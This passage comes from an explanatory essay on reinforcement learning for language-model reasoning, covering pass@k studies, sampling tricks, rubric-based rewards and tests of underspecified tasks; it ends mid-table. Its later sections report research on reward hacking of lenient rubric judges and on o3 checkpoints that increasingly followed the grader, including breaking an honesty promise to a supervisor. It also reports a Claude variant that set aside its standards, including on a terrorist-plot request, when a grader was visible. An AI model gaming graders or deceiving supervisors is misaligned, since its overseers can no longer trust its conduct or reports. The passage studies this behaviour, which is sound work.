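Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts average 0.49 above that and flawed attempts 0.21 below it, so training favours sound reasoning. The argument fails wherever a flawed shortcut gives the right answer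 more often than sound reasoning does. In their own training run, a substantial share of the correct answers to easy questions still came with flawed reasoning.

Luck probably doesn't explain all of the base models' recovery. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning behind the rarest successes themselves. They found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 school problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and on 5 of 6 such AIME problems. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues had larger ones, but relied on a judge model with 8 billion weights, which they ran several times on each answer and spot-checked by hand. Yue and colleagues also saw base models catch up on programming, where an answer can hardly pass a whole set of tests by accident.

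### Longer and staged training

Another reply is that most reinforcement learning runs are too short. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains a model for much longer and uses several techniques to keep it exploring. Its developers argue that such training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, particularly kinds of problem that its earlier training covered poorly.

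Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this question by question on small ProRL models, allowing at least 1,024 attempts. They point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so a base model could produce any solution, but some are too rare to find in a feasible number of attempts. Within the attempts allowed, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. When successes are very rare, a few questions will be gained or lost by chance, but chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains.

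The totals combine tasks with very different results. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both the starting model and the trained model solved every problem. On three other tasks, including another graph-colouring one, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. On a task about counting legs, the trained model scored 28 per cent to the starting model's 4 with one attempt, but 30 per cent to its 40 with 1,024. Longer training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, though it narrowed that range overall in these models. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so these results don't show how ProRL compares with a model trained only to predict human text.

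Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackled the problems on which every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. They repeated three stages three times:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out which ones the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Choose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, have a stronger model write out solutions, and fine-tune the model on them.
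3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hard ones but also enough solvable ones to produce some rewards.

Averaged over five models and three tests, the new models' pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the starting models', whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had never solved in 256 attempts, but no longer solved about 38 others.

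The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because some of the reasoning came from the stronger model's solutions. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the models solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, even though Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge reasoning about those problems. Something in the test conditions may have lowered its score, and some of the improvement may come from learning to handle those conditions.

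### Sharpening the distribution without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's better answers more frequent, a different way of sampling might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried sharpening, which means raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This makes probable answers more dominant and almost eliminates improbable ones.

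Lowering the "temperature", the usual way to make a model's output less random, applies the power to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect on a whole answer. Suppose a model can begin a solution with "Let", which has one possible continuation, or "Since", which has three equally likely ones. Both methods here use a power of 4.

| Whole answer | Original probability | Low temperature | Power sampling |
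|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| "Since" and each of its three continuations | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Low-temperature sampling applies the power to the probabilities of the first word, which increases the advantage of "Since" (0.60) over "Let" (0.40). Power sampling favors the answer beginning with "Let", because it applies the power to complete answers and that one is twice as probable as any other. It therefore avoids probable openings that lead only to improbable continuations.

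No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability, but sometimes keeps the other to avoid getting stuck. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block. On average, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

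The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| | MATH-500 (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

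Without training or an answer key, power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and does better on programming. Its answers also vary more, so its pass@k keeps rising where the trained model's levels off. However, low temperature alone provides two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500.

### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got a similar improvement by setting the first two tokens of the answer. For the base model Olmo-3-7B, one token is a full stop followed by a blank line, and the other is "Okay". With this opening, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent, also about the same as its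 trained version's.

They found these openings without using any correct answers. They took the 20 most probable openings under the base model, used each to sample 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

Reinforcement learning seems to find the same openings. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The base version of Olmo did about as well as the trained version when it continued from an opening the trained version had written. Fixing the opening before training improved Olmo about as much as 100 steps of reinforcement learning and Qwen about as much as 50, and further training added little.

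The opening did more than make the answers longer, since some other openings produced answers that were about twice as long but scored worse than answers with no fixed opening. Position also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38 to about 70 per cent, but inserting it in the third or a later paragraph lowered accuracy to 30 per cent or less.

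### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of these explanations on 120 AIME problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. In their main method, the base model writes the answer, but where the two models' first choices for the next token differ, the program uses the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions.

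| Method | Correct on one attempt (per cent) | Share of the training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | – |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

Power sampling did not consistently improve scores on these problems. On the 2024 problems, it scored 9.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary sampling and 16.7 per cent for always choosing the most probable token.

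Because the answers were long, four per cent still meant many changes. In the 38 correct answers that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, the trained model changed the text about 240 times per answer. Three quarters of these changes affected ordinary words, but a few turned a conclusion into a check. In one, the base model had just worked out a total, and the trained model supplied the first word of "Wait, but we need to ensure that we are not double-counting".

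When the researchers imitated these changes by forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had apparently learned when a check was useful.

This method still needs reinforcement learning, because the trained model processes the text throughout and selects what to change. It shows where in the text the benefit of training lies. It also complicates the dispute about capacity. At 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, but the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5 per cent. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because they helped more when the base model kept much of its variety. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't prove that training created new reasoning.

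### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement about power sampling comes from the use of different baselines. Karan and Du measured its gain over ordinary sampling with no sharpening. Zhang and colleagues measured its gain over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens each token's distribution and so leaves less room for improvement. On MATH-500, they found that power sampling raised scores by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised them by about 13.

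Sharpening is also likely to help less on harder problems, because it helps when the correct answer is more probable than any wrong answer. If a correct answer has probability 0.1 and a wrong one 0.2, raising both to the fourth power makes the wrong one 16 times as probable as the correct one. This is likely to happen more often on AIME, where Qwen3-4B-Base was right 10 per cent of the time, than on MATH-500, where it was right 71 per cent. The sampler also worked less well on longer answers. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12 to 22 per cent.

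Problem difficulty can't fully explain why an opening helped so much more in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because "Alright," also brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version on the 2024 AIME problems. That model is more than three times as large as the one Zhang and colleagues used, and its answers could run to 31,744 tokens instead of 8,192, which gave it more room to finish deliberating. The two teams also trained their comparison models on different problems and for different lengths of time, and an opening will recover a smaller share of the gain if the training achieved more. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

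### Where the base models learned to deliberate

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of "Okay" to the training text. The word is not an instruction to reason, but 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data begin with it. A good predictor should therefore predict a long, careful solution when an answer starts with "Okay", much as the predictor of the carers' forum predicted different advice after different opening sentences.

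They tested this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of mid-training text and training the model again. Before the change, answers that began with "Chicken" were correct 2.4 per cent of the time, and in one case the model invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the change, such answers were correct 37.2 per cent of the time, almost as often as those that began with "Okay". In other contexts, the model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or food. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective a prompt as "Think step by step".

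These results make simple comparisons between prediction and reinforcement learning less reliable. If a base model has already learned to predict reasoning written by other models, reinforcement learning may appear to add only an opening word, because much of what the model could have learned from it is already in the training text. The base model would still be evidence that next-token prediction can pass on such reasoning, but not that prediction could have produced the reasoning from human writing alone.

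It is unclear how far this applies beyond Olmo. Wang and colleagues repeated the data edits on SmolLM3, whose training text also includes synthetic traces. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which might reflect a difference in training data. Many RLVR experiments use Qwen models, and Wen and colleagues note that because they don't know what text Qwen2.5 was trained on, they can't tell whether it solves a problem or reproduces a memorized solution. Mid-training can't be the only source of the effect, though, because "Okay" already improved Olmo's accuracy before that stage.

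### Finding a first success

A synthetic task lets researchers control what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, using both kinds at least once, and a model got a reward only if every step was right.

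All three models learned to carry out each operation almost perfectly on its own. Before reinforcement learning, none of them solved any test problems in 64 attempts. Afterwards, two still solved none, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48 per cent. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning, with 64 attempts at each, and those few successes seem to have been enough to learn from.

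Qu also trained versions of these models on 100 or 300 worked combinations before reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are below, in per cent.

| Worked combinations | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

With 100 examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so the model could solve more problems within 64 attempts. With 300, the model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, and the larger gain was in reliability. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on whether the model sometimes succeeds beforehand. This may explain why studies of different models and tasks reach opposite conclusions, although the models here had fewer than 2 billion weights and the task was very simple.

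### Mathematics, code and problems without a test

In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning of the kind in these experiments mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The sceptic's premise is therefore roughly right about many small models and short training runs, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because those occasional successes came from prediction training.

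Selection can also enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve in practice, by making it more reliable at steps the base model could already take. Suppose a hard problem requires 20 independent decisions, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would teach it almost nothing. But it would solve a problem with five such decisions about once in 32 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If training on these easier problems raised its success rate on each decision to 95 per cent, it would solve the hard problem 36 per cent of the time.

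Real decisions are not independent or interchangeable. These experiments also used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the mathematical results of 2026, which came from much more powerful systems.

The method also depends on a test that marks each reply right or wrong, and no program can do that for replies to "Mum fell again last week. What should we do?" Developers can use other kinds of reward, but these have their own difficulties. If a test scored only the choice of care home, training would make the model less likely to ask about the mother's new tablets.

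A high pass@k is of little use to the family either. If one reply in 100 raises the question of the tablets, at least one of 256 replies very probably will. But somebody would have to read them all and recognise the one that mattered, whereas a mathematician can run 256 proofs through a proof checker.

The loss of variety may also be more serious for ill-structured problems. Over 16 attempts at the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, and the trained model in only 3.2. This does little harm if the answer is a number and the model usually finds it, but a family with several acceptable choices may need to see the problem in more than one way.

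Some habits learned from mathematics might still carry over to other problems. A model that has learned to check for double-counting might also check whether its plan for the mother depends on a brother who lives abroad. Karan and Du provide a little evidence for this. They tested three models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests such as recommendations and film reviews, with another language model as judge. All three scored somewhat higher after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. But most of those requests state fairly clearly what the user wants, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps a model that first has to work out what the problem is.

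## Training on tasks that have no answer key

An automatic check can't grade answers to a request like "Mum fell again last week. What should we do?", so reinforcement learning needs another source of reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56 per cent of language model use is open-ended, such as creative writing, brainstorming and advice.

### From preferences to rubrics

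The usual reward for such tasks comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. It typically gives each reply a score r and assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If 60 per cent of workers prefer a reply that recommends a care home to one that recommends a live-in carer, the first reply's score will be 0.41 higher. The gap is the same whether the workers have strong and opposite views about safety and independence or all find the two replies almost equally good. A conflict between goals can therefore disappear before the language model's own training starts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length, and that they need many comparisons.

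Developers can instead ask another language model to grade each reply from 1 to 10. This is inexpensive, but the grade doesn't show what the reply did well. Developers can get that detail by using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model can check separately. In the ageing parent example, the criteria might include "asks what she wants" and "asks whether her medication has changed".

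Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, with rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science.

1. A stronger model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria, seven or eight on average. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the answers against the criteria.
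4. GRPO updates the model using these scores.

In one version, the reward is a weighted average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a key, this is RLVR.

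One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applied the formula, used the patient's data correctly and recommended all 780 units at once would meet one essential and one important criterion, and score 0.32. If most of the other 15 answers were worse, training would make this one more likely.

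In a second version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so it can mark an answer down heavily for a dangerous dose. This version did better overall. The researchers tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The scores below come from 1,000 conversations held out of training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (per cent) |
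|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

So a model could write rubrics about as useful as the doctors' if it had a good answer to work from. But HealthBench is a favourable test for this method, since it also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. The results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, are better evidence that the training taught something more general. Accuracy there was up to 7 per cent higher than with training on the judge's rating alone.

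The importance labels had little effect. In a separate comparison, the model scored 37.2 per cent with them and 38.8 per cent without. So the gains don't show that the model had learned which criteria matter more.

### Gaming the judge, and gaps in the list

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model as judges in rubric-based training. Every 25 training steps, three leading models rechecked the answers against the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39 per cent of the new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger judge, they rejected 15 to 21 per cent, with no upward trend.

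The most common mistake was to pass a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires both a home visit and a medication review, a lenient judge may pass a reply that mentions only the visit. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge didn't solve the other problem, that the rubrics were incomplete. Even after training with that judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models grading without it preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including a particular piece of information, which a longer answer is more likely to do. Graders without a rubric can also make mistakes, but they could penalise faults the rubric didn't cover.

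### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the model improves. If all 16 answers meet a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the update. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore revise the rubric during training. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes another way to do this.

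Motwani and colleagues add one criterion at a time and use a frozen copy of the model they are training as the judge. This can work because recognising a good story is often easier than writing one, for models as well as people. When the starting model chose the best of several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 generally judged the chosen story better than a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

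The judge compares the answers in pairs on each criterion. An answer that beats five of seven others gets 0.71 for that criterion. Every 100 steps, the training program adds a criterion and gives it half the total weight, while the earlier ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each. The model is still rewarded for meeting the old criteria, but has less time to learn to game any one of them before the reward changes.

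The researchers compared this method with a fixed rubric by training Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the new method beat the starting model 73.9 per cent of the time and beat the fixed rubric 57.5 per cent of the time. Human readers preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5 per cent of the time. The model kept improving beyond 1,000 training steps with the new method, but stopped improving after a few hundred with the fixed rubric. The new method also raised the starting model's HealthBench result by 14.6 per cent, a larger gain than from training with a separate rubric for each question.

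But the advantage depends on the test. On another writing benchmark, the model scored 77.0 before training, 80.3 after training with the fixed rubric, and 80.9 after training with the new method. The new method also still needs a list of criteria, and changing their weights can't add a goal that isn't on the list.

### Why a weighted sum can miss a compromise

Most of these methods end by adding the goals into one number. Suppose a family scores three options from 0 to 1 on safety and independence. A care home gets (1, 0), staying at home alone gets (0, 1), and a live-in carer gets (0.4, 0.4). If safety has weight w and independence has weight 1 − w, the totals are

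$$w, \qquad 1-w, \qquad 0.4.$$

The first two add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. No choice of weights selects the carer, even though neither of the other options is better than it on both goals.

The compromise (0.4, 0.4) never wins because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes. A carer who scored 0.6 on both goals would lie above the line and would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. Weighted sums therefore exclude only the compromises that fall below the line.

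There is a case for excluding random choices between options. Tossing a coin between the care home and staying at home gives an average of 0.5 on each goal, which beats the carer on both. That matters to someone who cares about averages over thousands of families, but this family is deciding for one person, and either result of the toss would leave one of her needs entirely unmet.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. If a model proposes each option once and the goals have equal weights, the average reward is 0.47. The reward for suggesting the carer is below this average, so the update makes the model less likely to suggest it.

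Other rules treat the carer differently.

| Rule | Option selected |
|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | Care home or staying at home |
| At least 0.3 on each goal, then the highest sum | Live-in carer |
| Highest product of the two scores | Live-in carer |
| Safest option, with independence only as a tie-breaker | Care home |

Each rule requires its own judgement. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3, no option would pass. Under a strict ranking, a tiny gain in safety outweighs any loss of independence. Rankings are less extreme when criteria are pass or fail, because ties are common and lower-ranked criteria often determine the choice.

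In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score responses to tasks that involve pictures, giving essential criteria priority over additional ones. A program checks the criteria that have definite answers, and a judge model checks the others. Giving essential criteria priority could stop good arithmetic from making up for a dangerous dose of bicarbonate.

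Developers can also delay combining the scores. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues for judging separately whether a response is valid, whether it completes the task and how well it presents the result, since one overall score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Motwani and colleagues calculate a separate win rate for each criterion, but then add the rates together.

Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of their two versions comes closest to testing the sum directly. The version in which a judge gives one overall rating did better. That judge doesn't have to add anything, so it could rate the balanced option higher. But medical questions with a reference answer seldom require the kind of compromise in the example, so the result may have more to do with excusing minor omissions than with balancing goals.

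### Following the criteria or following the grader

A model can earn a high score by aiming for what a rubric describes, such as an accurate answer, or for what it thinks the grader will approve. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader approves of what the rubric describes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

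Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, using ordinary next-token prediction. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one programming style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks, which didn't mention either preference. If each copy tends to use the style that its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

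The documents needed two opposing preferences because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, apparently because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

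They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader rather than users or developers. Their choices between users and developers changed much less. In another test, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

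| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the extra fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition, so it may already have been acting as though completing the task was what counted.

The tendency appeared on many tasks whose prompts didn't ask for it, which is evidence against the sceptics' view that language models lack lasting aims. But it is a poor substitute for having several goals, as a person does. A model that considers a mother's safety and independence only because a grader checks for them has no reason to consider either when it infers that the grader has stopped checking.

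Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The checkpoints also came from a training run aimed at capabilities, so they don't show what training on advice with rubrics would have produced.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, helps to explain how such a tendency could spread. Let z be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be its reward. If answers reproduced in proportion to their rewards, and passed on the trait unchanged, the share with the trait would change by

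$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,z)}{\bar r}.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader checks, and these answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5. Their share would rise from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in one round. A trait can spread this way even if it only accompanies higher scores and doesn't cause them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a model during RLVR on school mathematics. The equation predicted the changes accurately, and a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker.

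Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

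Training on more kinds of problems reduces how often a narrow trick can be rewarded relative to a general strategy. If 10,000 training problems are split evenly among ten kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded on 1,000 problems, while a strategy that works on every kind can be rewarded on all 10,000. With 100 kinds, the trick can be rewarded on only 100 problems, while the general strategy can still be rewarded on all 10,000.

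Varied training tasks favour general strategies. Reward-seeking is one of these, but it competes with others that are also useful almost everywhere, such as checking one's work and, if the graders reward it, finding out what the user needs. Reward-seeking has an advantage over them wherever the grader makes mistakes.

### Evidence that human criteria get through

The opposing view is that training on many human criteria gives a model something like the standards behind them. Mahmoud and colleagues found some support for this by comparing the answers a model writes when it can see the rubric with those it tends to write when it can't. Early in training, the two kinds of answers grew more alike, and this growing similarity closely tracked the real improvement in the model's answers. The model had apparently learned to meet many of the criteria without seeing them.

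An OpenAI experiment suggests that such standards can carry over to other subjects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company added a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward gaming in other areas.

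A reward-seeking model might also do well on such tests if it detected that they were tests. The trained traits also held up better against hostile prompts and later harmful fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence, though a model that had only learned what graders score highly might also resist these to some extent.

Higher scores on open-ended tasks don't by themselves show that a model has learned human criteria. *SARL* (2026) rewarded a model for the structure of its reasoning, with no human judgement of the answers. The model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, still rose from 29.9 to 40.3.

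Both views may be right about the same model. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved about as well as the ordinary model, including refusing to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers presented such requests as graded tasks with a visible grader, it complied. It seems to have kept its other standards but learned to set them aside when it expected a score.

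### Who turns the problem into a well-structured one?

A rubric provides much of what Simon's first condition requires, which is a definite test and a way to apply it. Someone has to provide the rubric before training begins, so in that sense it converts an ill-structured problem into a better-structured one without solving it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that open-ended questions produce vague rubrics, so in *QUBRIC* they also rewrite the questions as specific scenarios that a judge can assess. The message about Mum's fall might become a page about an 82-year-old with two recent falls, a new prescription and a daughter nearby. That makes a better training question, but it removes the work of finding out which of those facts matter.

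A model can also do the conversion. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model searches for relevant facts and common mistakes, then writes the criteria for its own training. It did best overall after three rounds. Gunjal and colleagues' models also wrote useful rubrics without a reference answer, though their rubrics were more useful when they had one. So Roitblat's claim that people supply the structure doesn't hold for every rubric, even if people still choose the questions and design the procedure.

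Some standards are hard to write down in advance. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler. His model would have scored poorly on a rubric from 1543 that rewarded accuracy and simplicity. Astronomers first measured stellar parallax, an effect that his theory implied, in 1838.

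The trained model has no rubric when the family writes to it, so it has to supply the criteria itself. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure suggests that it can do this for questions like those in its training. Simon's architect also works on one well-structured piece at a time, but can discover a new requirement halfway through and change the problem. A model that did the same during training would earn a reward for it only if the rubric already covered that requirement or the judge could credit something outside the rubric.

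## Tests in which the model must work out what the problem is

A family that writes "Mum fell again last week. What should we do?" gives no criteria for a good answer and may not know which facts matter. Researchers have built several kinds of test that resemble this request in some way. In some, they delete information from a complete task or leave a mistake in it. In others, they supply every fact without naming the underlying problem, leave a rule unstated, or set a goal as vague as "become a better physicist".

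### Missing information

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether a model can choose the one question that would make a problem solvable. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. It can ask how many she had at first, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing. The problem amounts to

$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1,$$

so only a question about $x_0$, the number she started with, will help. Li and colleagues built their problems so that one more fact, at most, would settle the answer.

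The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model has to work out which of her traits to ask about to determine whether she has another. The planning problems give only part of the starting arrangement of some blocks, and the model has to find the missing fact that determines the shortest way to rearrange them. The mathematics problems are at school level and are written in words or as equations. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

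| | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Simple search program | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

The logic and planning problems offered about 40 options on average, so these scores are better than chance. But a simple program could find nearly all the answers by searching up to ten steps. Much of the difficulty is tracing a chain of dependencies back from the target, which is also what small models failed to learn in the path-star task.

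Li and colleagues also looked only at problems whose complete versions the model could solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this filter on all 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question only 37 per cent of the time. On the planning problems that passed, it chose correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. Li and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from it. But the filter was lenient, because the complete logic problems had true-or-false answers and a model needed to get only one of several versions right. Even Gemma 2 2B, a small model that chose the right question 0.1 per cent of the time, passed on 1,101 of the logic problems.

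These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Their task was also easier than an adviser's, because the list of possible questions hinted that something might be missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted four kinds of information from long tasks to test whether AI agents notice a gap without this hint.

- *Goals.* The agent has to write "the summary", but doesn't know for whom or how long.
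- *Constraints.* It has to list the "top" customers, which could mean by revenue or by number of orders.
- *Inputs.* It has to use the latest dataset, but doesn't know where that is.
- *Context.* It has to send a report to "the team", and there are several teams.

A language model first divided each task into pieces and estimated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two important pieces and had agents attempt the shortened task several times. If every attempt failed, they classed the gap as critical. They excluded deletions that left a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

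They also ran the tasks with a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted information and answered only questions about it. The table covers 100 tasks that require outside tools and shows the percentage that each model completed at least once in three attempts. The last column shows the percentage of attempts in which the model asked at least one question.

| | Complete task | Information missing | Missing, but can ask | Asked |
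|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
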